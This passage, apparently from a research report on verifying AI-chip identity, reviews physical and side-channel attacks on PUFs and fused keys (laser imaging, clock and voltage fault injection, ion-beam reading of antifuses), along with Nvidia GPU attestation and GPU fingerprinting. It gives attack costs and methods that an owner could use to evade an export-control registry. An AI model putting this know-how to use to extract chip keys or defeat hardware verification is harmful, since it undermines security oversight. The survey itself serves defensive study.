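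Two experiments on chips without PUFs show how exposed such keys can be. The first, reported in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020), extracted full keys from an encryption circuit on a 60-nanometre FPGA. The circuit used masking, which splits each secret bit into random shares whose XOR gives the bit. The number of noisy power measurements needed for an attack grows exponentially with the number of shares. A laser snapshot shows all the shares at once, so the work grows only in proportion to their number. When the register locations were known, the estimated scanning time was 65 minutes for three shares and 108 for five. When they were unknown, capturing the snapshots of a two-share version took 24 hours. The attacker had to be able to stop the clock or find a period when the registers did not change.

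Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues then showed in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) that an attacker can extract keys without understanding the chip's layout. They trained neural networks on laser images of chips holding known keys, and the networks learned to read unknown keys from new images. The targets were the key memory of a 20-nanometre FPGA, the SRAM of a 180-nanometre microcontroller and the registers of a 60-nanometre FPGA. A full laser system costs about $1 million, but laboratories rent one out with an operator for about $300 an hour. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* had already shown that a cheaper system, which the 2021 paper prices at around $100,000, could read an FPGA key within minutes.

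The neural-network method requires a training chip whose key the attacker can set at will. Krachenfels and colleagues concede that this excludes keys in memory that can be written only once. A key derived directly from a PUF should have the same protection, because nobody can choose it. However, many devices use such a root key to decrypt other keys, which also end up in registers and which the owner may be able to set.

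Anyone who claims that a PUF resists physical attack should therefore specify whether the chip is off or running. When it is off, an SRAM PUF protects its key better than a readable memory would. When it is running, the PUF key is as exposed as a stored one, and the chip also contains an error-correction decoder that handles the secret and may leak it. However, the PUF key need exist only briefly during operation, and Ruchti, Gruber and Pehl (2022) point out in *When the Decoder Has to Look Twice* that tamper sensors can concentrate on that period.

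### Leakage from the PUF and its decoder

A side-channel attack can infer secrets without looking inside a circuit's transistors, because the circuit's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the bits it processes. Merli, Schuster and colleagues used this leakage to extract a PUF-derived key from a fuzzy extractor on an FPGA (*Side-Channel Analysis of PUFs and Fuzzy Extractors*). Merli, Stumpf and Sigl later recovered secrets from the power consumption of the error-correction module (*Protecting PUF Error Correction by Codeword Masking*, 2013).

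The PUF itself may also leak. Each loop of a ring-oscillator PUF emits a signal at its own frequency, so an attacker who can separate these signals learns how the loops rank by frequency without seeing any response bits. Ruchti and colleagues cite successful electromagnetic attacks on this type. They also cite attacks that did not require opening the chip on two related designs, the loop PUF and the TERO PUF, whose rings oscillate only briefly before settling. *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Tebelmann, 2023) examines these ring-based designs and the BCH decoders that often follow them.

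An attacker holding the chip can probably change its helper data if that data is in ordinary external memory, and can use this to influence the chip. In their paper on ring oscillators, Delvaux and Verbauwhede argued that such changes could reveal part or all of the key in several designs, including the group-based PUF of Yin and colleagues. In these designs, the helper data affects how the chip compares its loops. A suitable change makes key recovery fail more often for one value of a secret bit than for the other, so the attacker needs to see only whether the key still works.

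The code-offset construction resists this simple version of the attack because flipping a bit of its helper data adds one error for the decoder, whatever the value of the corresponding secret bit. Ruchti and colleagues showed that the construction can still leak information about the secret when the attacker also disturbs the decoder's clock. The resulting faults made whether key recovery succeeded depend on the secret. They tested a decoder for a 64-bit secret on 15 FPGA boards.

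In one experiment, Ruchti and colleagues left the helper data unchanged and learned the right timing for each board from a different board. On 12 of the boards, this left an average of about 11 bits to guess, or a couple of thousand possibilities. They learned almost nothing useful from the other three. The conditions favoured the attacker because the disturbance came from a circuit inside the FPGA and the PUF noise was artificial. Even so, the experiment shows that preventing changes to helper data is not always enough to stop an attack.

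### Masking and checks on helper data

Merli and colleagues proposed codeword masking to protect the decoder. Before decoding, the chip XORs a random codeword *m* with the noisy codeword *c* XOR *e*. In a linear code, the XOR of two codewords is another codeword, so the decoder turns *c* XOR *e* XOR *m* into *c* XOR *m*. It corrects the same errors without handling *c* on its own. Suppose the code repeats each bit three times, *c* and *m* are both 111, and noise flips the middle bit of *c*. The decoder receives 010 and returns 000, which the chip XORs with *m* to recover 111.

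Merli and colleagues attacked a masked version and found that it withstood power analysis. Ruchti and colleagues found that masking protected less well against clock faults. It left an average of about 51 of the 64 secret bits to guess, but only 19 on the most vulnerable board. The protection depended on the mask and the codeword reaching the decoder at almost exactly the same moment. Manufacturing variation caused small differences in delay between boards, which upset this timing and determined which boards leaked.

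Authenticating the helper data is the usual defence against manipulation. One method includes a hash of the helper data in the calculation of the final key, so any change produces a wrong key. This removes the signal that Delvaux and Verbauwhede's attacks use, but not the one in Ruchti's experiment, which left the helper data unchanged. The decoder also processes the altered data before the wrong key appears, so an attacker can measure its power consumption during that step. A chip could avoid this by checking the manufacturer's signature on the helper data before reading the PUF.

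According to Ruchti and colleagues, the only complete defence against their attack is to keep a permanent count of failed recoveries. This has the same drawbacks as a lifetime limit on queries. A more practical option for a large processor is a decoder that takes in all the bits at once, though it needs more silicon. They consider the attack infeasible against such a decoder but did not test one.

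### Sensors, coatings and enclosures

Sensors could detect a laser attack in progress. The 2020 paper by Krachenfels and colleagues suggests, but does not test, temperature sensors that run independently of the main clock and internal voltage regulators to stop an attacker from manipulating the supply. Ordinary silicon light sensors would not detect the laser, because its light passes through silicon without freeing electrons. Helfmeier and colleagues are sceptical of sensors in general, because earlier attackers had bypassed several at once on chips without PUFs.

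Some prefer to make the key depend on the chip's physical protection. A coating PUF covers the chip with a layer of randomly placed particles, and sensors underneath measure the layer's electrical properties. An enclosure PUF does something similar with a wrapping around an entire module. Cutting through the layer changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer rebuild its key. This would supply the tamper evidence that SRAM PUFs lack, even if the intrusion happened while the power was off.

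Helfmeier and colleagues argued for coating PUFs on the basis of their design but did not test one, so experiments are still needed to answer several questions. A coating over the front of the chip does not protect the back, where most of these attacks enter. An active coating on the back could block the light and detect its own removal, but in 2021 Krachenfels and colleagues knew of none ready for mass production. Error correction has to tolerate the effects of heat and ageing without also tolerating those of a small hole in the coating. A coating also might not stop leakage through the power supply, which an attacker can measure without opening anything.

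According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022), certain optical PUFs remain unclonable even if an attacker knows their entire structure, because no fabrication method can reproduce it. Their security therefore doesn't depend on keeping the structure secret. This works well if the verifier shines the light on the object and observes the result directly. A remote verifier receives only bits, which an attacker who knows the structure might be able to calculate, so the verifier would also have to trust the device that reads the PUF.

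### The 2026 review of PUFrt

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, recognized PUFsecurity's commercial root-of-trust block, PUFrt, under its security review programme. The independent review became public in October 2026. PUFrt supplies the secret that distinguishes each chip in Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust in data-centre chips, according to Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*. The server-management chip maker ASPEED already uses PUFrt in Caliptra products.

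Tetrel Security completed the review on 29 July, and EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* reports the results. Both findings concern fault injection, the deliberate disturbance of a working circuit:

- Faults could change the settings that hide certain stored bits, exposing values that should stay hidden. In a small percentage of attempts, they also permanently changed bits in the PUF or the antifuse memory.
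- Faults could potentially make the random number generator repeat its output. Tetrel described this as a possibility and did not observe it.

Both findings scored 1.0 out of 10 for severity, and Tetrel judged that exploiting either would take considerable specialist effort. The recognition covers only the version reviewed. According to Tetrel Security's *Open Compute Project* page, clients may release a shorter report instead of the full one.

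The findings are reassuring for an ordinary buyer because the review looked specifically for physical attacks and side-channel leakage. PSA Certified (2024) had also certified PUFsecurity's larger PUFcc block after tests by the Riscure laboratory. But the severity score is lower for attacks that need physical access and unusual skill. The owner of an export-controlled chip already has physical access and may be able to hire people with the skill.

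Permanent changes to PUF bits are a particular concern for chip identity because an owner who wanted a chip to disappear from a registry could change enough bits that the chip could no longer produce its key, without ever learning the key. PUFsecurity's Design & Reuse article had already listed fault protection for the hiding mechanism as a countermeasure, so the review also shows why a list of features cannot replace testing.

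### Old targets and advanced chips

Most of the chips in these experiments used manufacturing processes that were already old. The table lists the experiments by feature size.

| Work | Target | Feature size | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nedospasov and colleagues | SRAM PUFs on two microcontrollers | about 600 and 300 nm | laser through the back | start-up values |
| Helfmeier and colleagues | SRAM PUF on a microcontroller | 180 nm | laser through the back | start-up values |
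| Tajik and colleagues | eight-stage arbiter PUF | 180 nm | light from the back | path delays |
| Oren and colleagues | SRAM PUFs | 65 nm | chip unopened | PUF response |
| Krachenfels and colleagues | registers of a masked cipher, no PUF | 60 nm | laser through the back | full key |
| Krachenfels and colleagues | key memory of an FPGA, no PUF | 20 nm | laser through the back | full key |

The 20-nanometre result is less relevant to a modern processor than it seems, because the FPGA's key memory had unusually large cells, larger even than the 2.5 by 1.9 micrometre cells of the 180-nanometre microcontroller. The laser spot was about 1 micrometre across, so it could single out a cell. If a cell were only 0.2 micrometres on each side, about 20 would fit under the same spot. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest that image processing might separate the overlapping signals, but they had not tried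 it.

A special lens in contact with the silicon would narrow the gap by improving the resolution to about 0.2 micrometres, and failure analysts have used one to probe 10-nanometre chips. Newer packaging also helps the attacker, because advanced chips increasingly sit face down on their packages, which leaves the back accessible. The 20-nanometre FPGA needed no preparation, while the older chips had to be removed from their packages.

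For AI chips, the threat is therefore plausible but undemonstrated. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner might be able to extract the keys in Nvidia's GPUs with laser microscopes or focused ion beams, and note that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced physical attacks. For the laser attack, they cite the 2021 experiments, none of which involved a GPU or a dense memory made with a recent process. Replacing the stored key with an SRAM PUF would stop an attacker from finding the key in an unpowered chip. But the rebuilt key would still appear in the registers, so a designer would have to protect those registers, the decoder and the back of the chip.

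## Stored keys: how fuses hold an identity and what AI chips carry today

An SRAM PUF leaves no key in an unpowered chip for an attacker to find. How much this improves security depends on how hard it is to read a key stored in permanent memory, and on who could have kept a copy when the key was written there.

### How fuses and antifuses store a bit

A fuse is a link that conducts well until the chip breaks it. In a common type of electrical fuse, or eFuse, the link is a narrow strip of silicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that carries most of the current. A strong current pushes the silicide towards one end of the strip, and the link then conducts poorly. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues cite a design whose resistance rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000, a difference a simple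 circuit can read.

In an antifuse, the device used in the oxide-rupture PUF, a high voltage turns an insulator into a conductor, the reverse of what happens in a fuse. Modern antifuses use the thin oxide under a transistor's gate as the insulator, so they need no extra manufacturing steps.

Antifuse memory starts as all 0s, and a chip can change a 0 to a 1 but never back. A random 256-bit key has about 128 zeros, and changing any of them to a 1 would alter the key, so the memory also needs locks that prevent later writing.

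Stored bits need much less error correction than bits from a PUF. The antifuse memory that Zonenberg and colleagues studied can store each 16-bit word in 24 cells, using the extra eight for error correction. A 128-bit key then takes 192 cells, compared with 1,785 in the SRAM design described earlier.

### How the key gets into the chip

One way to load a key is injection. A factory server generates a random key and sends it to the chip, which writes it to its fuses. A careful manufacturer uses a tamper-resistant server, encrypts the key on its way to the chip and erases the server's copy, but a buyer can't confirm any of this. Someone who broke into the server could collect the keys of thousands of chips without physical access to any of them.

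The chip can instead generate its own key, write it to its fuses and output only the public key. No copy then exists elsewhere if the factory has loaded genuine firmware and closed the test connections. The chip also needs a good random number generator. If a faulty generator could produce only 2³² (about four billion) different keys, a fleet of five million chips would contain about 2,900 pairs with the same key, and an attacker could try every possible key.

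| Source of the key | Who could have a copy | What a dishonest factory could do |
|---|---|---|
| Factory server | anyone with access to the server or its backups | keep keys, load one key into two chips, certify false keys |
| Chip's random number generator | nobody, if the generator is sound and test access is closed | load altered firmware, certify false keys |
| PUF | nobody, if the response never leaves the chip | record the response at enrolment, certify false keys |

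TechInsights' *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* gives the example of a company that saves money by loading identifiers in an insecure factory and later finds several chips with the same identifier. PUFs remove the need to inject a secret, so the article is partly right to present them as a way to make secure manufacturing unnecessary. But a verifier trusts a public key only because someone has certified that it came from a genuine chip. An employee who could get a certificate for a key pair made on a laptop would have a valid identity without a chip, whether the real chips used PUFs or stored keys.

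### Reading permanent memory

Permanent memory has to keep its data without power, so each programmed bit leaves a lasting physical trace, though some traces are much easier to see than others.

| Memory | Trace of a programmed bit | How an analyst can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal link cut by a laser | gap in the top layer | optical microscope |
| Metal fuse | ruptured strip | electron microscope, after removing any layers above |
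| eFuse | missing silicide | electron microscope, after exposing the strip |
| Gate-oxide antifuse | break in a layer that can be as thin as 1 nanometre | high-resolution electron microscope, using thin cross-sections |

Antifuses had a reputation for high security because reading them by cross-section is slow and expensive. A commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues just over $3,000 per cross-section, and they estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

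They found a much cheaper method. A broken antifuse conducts and an intact one does not, so the two look different under a focused ion beam, and one image covers many cells. They worked out the layout in about three days using two sample chips, and an attacker would need to do this only once for each design. They estimate that reading each target chip, which destroys it, would then take a day of preparation and a few hours with the instrument. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. Five hours with an operator would cost about $2,000.

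The result is incomplete because the cells in this memory share electrical contacts in pairs. The image shows whether at least one cell of a pair holds a 1, but not which. If a key's partner cells are all unused, the attacker learns the whole key, and Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common in real products. If the partner cells hold another random key, both bits are 0 in about a quarter of the pairs, which reveals about 32 bits of a 128-bit key. Each of the other 96 bits is a 1 with probability two-thirds, which leaves far too many possibilities to search.

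Storing the opposite value in each partner cell makes every pair look the same. Zonenberg and colleagues warn that a refined attack could probably defeat this countermeasure. They also recommend giving each device its own key, so reading one chip does not compromise a whole product line. Separate keys limit the damage to a manufacturer but do not protect the identity of the chip under attack.

### The RP2350 challenge

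The antifuse attack was an entry in a public contest. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the antifuse memory of its new RP2350 microcontroller. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the secret was 128 bits long, and the chip protected it with a read lock and a firmware signature check. Nobody won within the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

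Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries and a fifth attack, which came from Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired. All five required physical access to the chip.

| Equipment | Result | Condition of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the antifuse memory's power supply | debugging access, which exposed the secret | modified, but running |
| Disturbance of the main supply voltage | attacker's code ran and could read the secret | unmodified and running |
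| Laser aimed at the back of the chip | attacker's firmware passed the signature check | package partly ground away, but running |
| Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil | locked memory became readable | unmodified and running |
| Focused ion beam | combined values of paired bits | destroyed |

Muench, Cullen and colleagues later described the attacks in a single paper, *Security through Transparency*. The laser equipment was home-made, and Keysight puts the cost of such a system at under €1,000. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated both the cost of laser attacks and the effectiveness of its circuit for detecting voltage faults.

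The four attacks on a running chip made the RP2350 expose its own memory. They would also threaten a PUF key that the processor's software could read, but they are weaker evidence that a stored key is vulnerable when only a dedicated circuit can reach it. The ion beam attack tests the storage itself more directly.

The difference also affected what Raspberry Pi could repair. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip in 2025 that corrected the weaknesses behind the other attacks but left the antifuse array unchanged. The company instead planned to publish advice on storing secrets in a harder-to-read form.

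An owner who wants to use a processor in one place while another device impersonates it elsewhere needs a way to extract the key without destroying the processor. The ion beam result comes from one memory design in a 40-nanometre process. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physics to apply to many other designs, but have not shown this for an AI chip.

### The identity in Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs offer confidential computing, which protects customers' data from whoever runs the server. Before sending data, the customer needs attestation, a statement signed with the chip's key that proves the chip's identity and what firmware it runs. Each H100 therefore has its own elliptic-curve key pair and a certificate for the public key.

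Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, describe a root of trust on the GPU and a key "fused onto the GPU". Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed more of the system from Nvidia's patents, its driver code and experiments on an H100. In outline, it works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses and certifies the matching public key.
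2. When the power comes on, a security processor starts from code that nobody can change and checks the next piece of firmware. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies this processor as the GPU's internal root of trust.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
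4. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been withdrawn.
5. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature and compares the records with reference values from Nvidia.

Altered firmware would change the measurements and therefore the attestation key, so the firmware could not reuse the old key. This gives no protection if someone extracts the identity key, because the thief could certify a new attestation key and sign convincing reports on an ordinary computer. Security would then depend on Nvidia discovering the theft and revoking the certificate.

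Public accounts disagree about which part of the GPU protects the key. Nvidia's patents assign this job to a security processor called SEC2, while an Nvidia conference talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), attributes the claim that only SEC2 can read the identity key to the same patents. A patent is weak evidence of what a company built. The white paper confirms that there is a fused key, but not that only SEC2 can read it. It also doesn't specify whether a factory server injects the key or the GPU generates it, or whether the "fuse" is an eFuse or an antifuse.

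In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer suspected that two H100 cards were counterfeit or refurbished. The suggested check of the GPU's identity required switching it to confidential mode and using it with an Intel or AMD processor that supports that mode. The mode is also available on chips Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, since NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list firmware for the H800 and H20.

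A genuine GPU can also fail attestation after a repair. NVIDIA sometimes blows additional fuses on Hopper GPUs in customers' hands to disable faulty memory channels. This changes the measurements, so they no longer match the expected values with some driver versions. A verifier that treated every failure as evidence of tampering would wrongly accuse the owners of these GPUs.

### Physical attacks and the question of a PUF

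Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should resist "basic physical attacks", such as inserting devices into the GPU's data connections. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Gu and colleagues take "sophisticated physical attacks" to include opening the GPU's package to probe the connections inside. They think the dense packaging makes this difficult and that trying it would likely damage the chip. In the 2025 version, they call it "highly impractical".

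That judgment may be reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious server operator. It is less reassuring if the attacker owns many GPUs and can accept losing several while practising. The exclusion means that Nvidia does not promise to protect the key against a well-equipped laboratory, though the key may still be hard to extract.

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 met Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a four-level US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, which helps only if someone inspects the chip. It does not require the chip to withstand a laser microscope or an ion beam, so the certification does not show that the H100 can resist these attacks.

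Nertney and Mandakolathur do not mention a PUF, and Gu and colleagues describe the identity key only as fused. The GPUs could still have a PUF, because a chip can use one to encrypt a key held in fuses. Chip makers do not always advertise such details. Pim Tuyls of Intrinsic ID told Data Center Knowledge that some customers used the company's PUF in their secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor, but would not name them. The public evidence therefore supports calling Nvidia's identity a stored key, but does not show how the GPU protects that key.

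### Encrypting a stored key with a PUF

A designer can combine the two approaches by encrypting the identity key with the PUF key, as with the RSA keys mentioned earlier, so that the fuses hold only the encrypted version. Intrinsic ID's *How Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) Are Creating Trust* describes this arrangement as a way to protect any number of keys with one PUF.

An attacker who images the fuses of a dead chip gets only encrypted data. Decrypting it requires the PUF response, which for an SRAM PUF means attacking the chip while it runs. This encryption does not protect the decrypted key in the chip's registers or a copy kept by the factory server that injected it. The chip also loses its identity if ageing or heat prevents it from rebuilding the PUF key, even if every fuse is intact.

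The benefit may be smaller with an oxide-rupture PUF, whose response can in principle be read with the power off. Zonenberg and colleagues did not test one. If the two layers of each PUF bit shared a contact, as the cells in the RP2350 do, every pair would look the same under their current method. The pairs might be readable if the contacts were separate.

PUF-protected keys are already in commercial chips. Data Center Knowledge reported that Intrinsic ID's technology was in 80 chip families from companies including NXP, Intel and the FPGA maker Xilinx. Analog Devices' *ChipDNA Embedded Security PUF Technology* describes a security chip that can use its PUF key either to encrypt data in permanent memory or directly as a private key for signatures, in which case the chip has no stored identity key to extract.

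### DICE and Caliptra

A PUF can also supply the secret from which a chip derives its other identities. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, is an industry standard for deriving them at start-up. Each device begins with a unique device secret, and unchangeable code combines it with a hash of the first firmware that the manufacturer can update. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, give the basic formula as

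CDI = Hash(UDS ‖ Hash(FMC))

UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first mutable code, and ‖ means concatenation. The result, called the compound device identifier, is the secret for the next layer of software, which repeats the process. If anyone changes a layer's firmware, that layer and every later one get different keys. Nvidia's attestation key follows the same principle, and the company lists DICE in a glossary for its attestation system.

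The formula works equally well with a device secret from fuses or from a PUF. Sisinni and colleagues built a version for small devices in which a ring-oscillator PUF rebuilds the secret at each start-up. The manufacturer never learns the secret, and the whole scheme added less than 1% to the boot time.

Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, also uses DICE. It normally stores the device secret in permanent memory in obfuscated form, and the chip needs a second key to recover it. Chip designers may build that key into the metal wiring, which makes it the same on every chip of the design. eMemory, which developed the oxide-rupture PUF, argues in Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon* (August 2026) that one successful reverse-engineering effort would then defeat the protection for the whole product line. It proposes using its PUF as the device secret, or encrypting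 the permanent memory with a key from the PUF.

eMemory is right that a shared key is a weak point, but its phrase "global break" overstates the result. Someone who learned the wiring key would still have to read the permanent memory of each chip to recover that chip's secret. If this required destroying the chip, the attacker could not impersonate a whole fleet and keep the fleet working. The shared key would matter more if an attacker could read the memory through a software flaw or a fault in a running chip.

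### What other AI-chip makers disclose

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all design AI accelerators, launched Caliptra in 2022 as a shared, published design for a root of trust. Buyers can inspect the open parts of the design, including how it derives keys and signs attestations. Caliptra does not require a particular source for the device secret. ASPEED's server-management chips use a PUF with Caliptra, but another company could use ordinary fuses.

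A buyer judging how well an accelerator protects its identity would need to know what kind of memory or PUF holds the secret, who generated it, and which physical attacks an independent laboratory tried. Nvidia has published enough for a customer to check a GPU's signature, but its white paper leaves out most of these details. The next generation may undergo some further testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the security controller of Nvidia's Vera processor entered review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2026.

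## Fingerprinting GPUs that have no PUF built in

Nvidia has not disclosed a PUF in its GPUs, and nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has left the factory. But every chip varies slightly from the next, so a program running on an ordinary GPU might measure enough of this variation to distinguish that GPU from others of the same model. A verifier could then identify GPUs already in data centres without relying on their fused keys.

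*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) uses the term "software PUF" for a PUF that uses hardware designed for another purpose and obtains its response through software alone. The SRAM PUFs on ordinary microcontrollers described earlier fit this definition. A built-in PUF may use the same physical variation, but its designer can place the compared parts side by side and send the response straight to a key circuit that no program can read. A software fingerprint usually passes through a driver and an operating system that the owner controls. It may also mix manufacturing variation with the effects of temperature, software versions and other programs.

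### Start-up memory on the GTX 295

In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) made an early search for such a fingerprint in the start-up contents of memory, which SRAM PUFs also use. They first tried an AMD processor, but even the earliest code they could run found only zeros or data left by other software. They had more success with Nvidia's GTX 295, a graphics card with two GPUs, each containing 30 processing units with 16 KiB of working memory apiece. A short program copied out this memory without first writing to it, which gave 490,800 bytes per GPU, far more than a key needs.

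Repeated readings of one GPU's memory differed from the first in about 5% of bits. Across the 17 GPUs tested, readings from different devices differed in 40% to 60% of bits. The memory therefore behaved much like a purpose-built SRAM PUF.

Then the researchers upgraded the driver, and the new version cleared large amounts of the memory before their program could read it. They could get no start-up data from a newer Nvidia card or from any card made by ATI, a rival brand. Clearing memory is good practice because it keeps one program from reading secrets left behind by another. The memory cells of a modern GPU presumably still have their imbalances, but only the manufacturer can provide a way to read them.

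Access to the pattern would not have been enough for a secure identity because, as Van Aubel and colleagues point out, anyone with administrator rights could read it and impersonate the machine. They suggest a processor instruction that uses the pattern without releasing it, which would amount to a built-in PUF.

### Timing the units of a GPU

Later researchers measured speed instead. A GPU divides its work among many similar units, some of which run slightly faster than others. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed that a web page can detect these differences. The page makes the GPU draw several points at once, one of which requires a much slower calculation than the rest. The total drawing time then depends mainly on the unit that handles the slow point. Repeating this with a different slow point each time produces a list of times that serves as the fingerprint.

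The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. Among ten machines with Nvidia GTX 1650 GPUs, a classifier identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The best accuracy for a group of 23 Intel machines was 63.7%. To check that the fingerprint came from the processor, the researchers swapped the processors of two computers. The classifier then identified each computer as the one its processor had come from.

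The fingerprint also depended on software and restarts. A classifier trained on one version of the Chrome browser was about 90% accurate on that version but only about 60% on the next. Training on several versions restored accuracy to about 90%. On a group of ten machines, accuracy was up to 93% before a restart and 50.3% after it. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while the fingerprints of others changed considerably. A fingerprint that changes after a restart is of little use for tracking a GPU over several years.

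A 2026 journal version, *DrawnApart*, by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, adds more encouraging evidence from volunteers' computers. For over 130 days, a device's fingerprints stayed much closer, on average, to its own first fingerprint than to those of other devices. The paper also tests a defence against thieves who log in to an account by copying the victim's browser details, including the name of the GPU. The website times a drawing task and compares the result with the average for the named GPU. At a setting that caught 99% of impostors, only 19.4% of honest visits passed. In the other honest visits, users would have to confirm their identity another way, such as with a code sent to their phone.

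That may be acceptable for a website, but a chip registry could not treat four out of five genuine chips as suspect. The defence also checks the type of GPU and its software, not the individual device. Laor and colleagues argue that even an attacker with identical hardware could not reliably evade it. However, every impostor in their test had a different GPU description from the victim's, whereas an owner hiding the resale of an export-controlled GPU would use another of the same model as the decoy.

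*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) suggests that newer Nvidia GPUs of the same model also differ. It compares two L40 data-centre GPUs by measuring how long each streaming multiprocessor, a unit that carries out the GPU's calculations, takes to fetch data from a shared memory cache. The average times were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. For individual multiprocessors, the difference between the two GPUs had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while measurement noise was 0.006 cycles. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time.

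Part of this difference may come from which multiprocessors are disabled on each chip rather than from random variation in transistors. The L40's chip has 144 multiprocessors, of which Nvidia enables 142, and the disabled pair can differ from chip to chip. There are 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 possible pairs. If chips differed only in their disabled pair, a fleet of five million would contain nearly 500 chips with each pair on average. Separating the two effects would require testing many more GPUs, including some with the same pair disabled.

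*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using a similar map of delays to check which GPU a cloud customer has received. The map hardly changed while the GPU was fully loaded, with correlations above 0.999 between readings. But those readings came from a single run, so they don't show whether the map stays stable after restarts or as the GPU ages. The two GPUs compared were different products, and the paper relies on earlier work to claim that the method can distinguish GPUs of the same model.

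### Threads racing for a counter

Another way to compare the units is to have threads, the small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel, race for a lock that only one can hold at a time. A prototype in the 2022 *DrawnApart* paper took only 150 milliseconds to record the order in which the threads got the lock, and that order identified ten Intel machines with 98% accuracy. Laor and Oren's *LockedApart* developed this idea with a newer browser interface. On six identical machines with GTX 1650 GPUs, its method was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and up to 1.5 times as accurate.

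Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, replaced the lock with a shared counter. Each thread reads the counter and adds one, so the number it reads shows its place in the order of access. Their classifier identified devices from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy.

Tee and Happel adapted the counter method to data-centre GPUs. They wanted a way to check a chip's location that would still work even if the owner had extracted its key. The manufacturer would enrol each GPU's fingerprints before sale. A trusted server would later request a new fingerprint and use the response time to calculate the farthest away the GPU could be.

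To prevent replay, their function takes a seed, a number that works like the challenge of a strong PUF:

1. The server sends a seed that it has not used before with this GPU.
2. After a warm-up, the GPU uses the seed to choose one thread in each multiprocessor and a delay for each thread.
3. The chosen threads wait for their delays and then race to read and increment the counter.
4. The GPU repeats the race over many rounds, with new threads and delays, and periodically brings all its multiprocessors back into step.
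5. It returns all the numbers that the threads read.

The server adds up the absolute differences between these numbers and the recorded ones. The table shows an invented example with four multiprocessors and one round.

| Reading | Numbers read by the four threads | Difference from GPU A's record |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A, recorded | 2, 0, 3, 1 | – |
| GPU A, later | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
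| GPU B | 0, 3, 1, 2 | 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 |

Two threads changed places in GPU A's later reading, but it is still much closer to the record than GPU B's.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud marketplace and ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests, and averaged the results over the possible splits. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Most fingerprints from the same GPU were similar, but an occasional run differed greatly. When they ran each test twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

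In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, so an owner cannot respond to a new seed by replaying the answer to an old one. The test does not rule out the owner calculating the new answer.

### From 24 GPUs to a fleet

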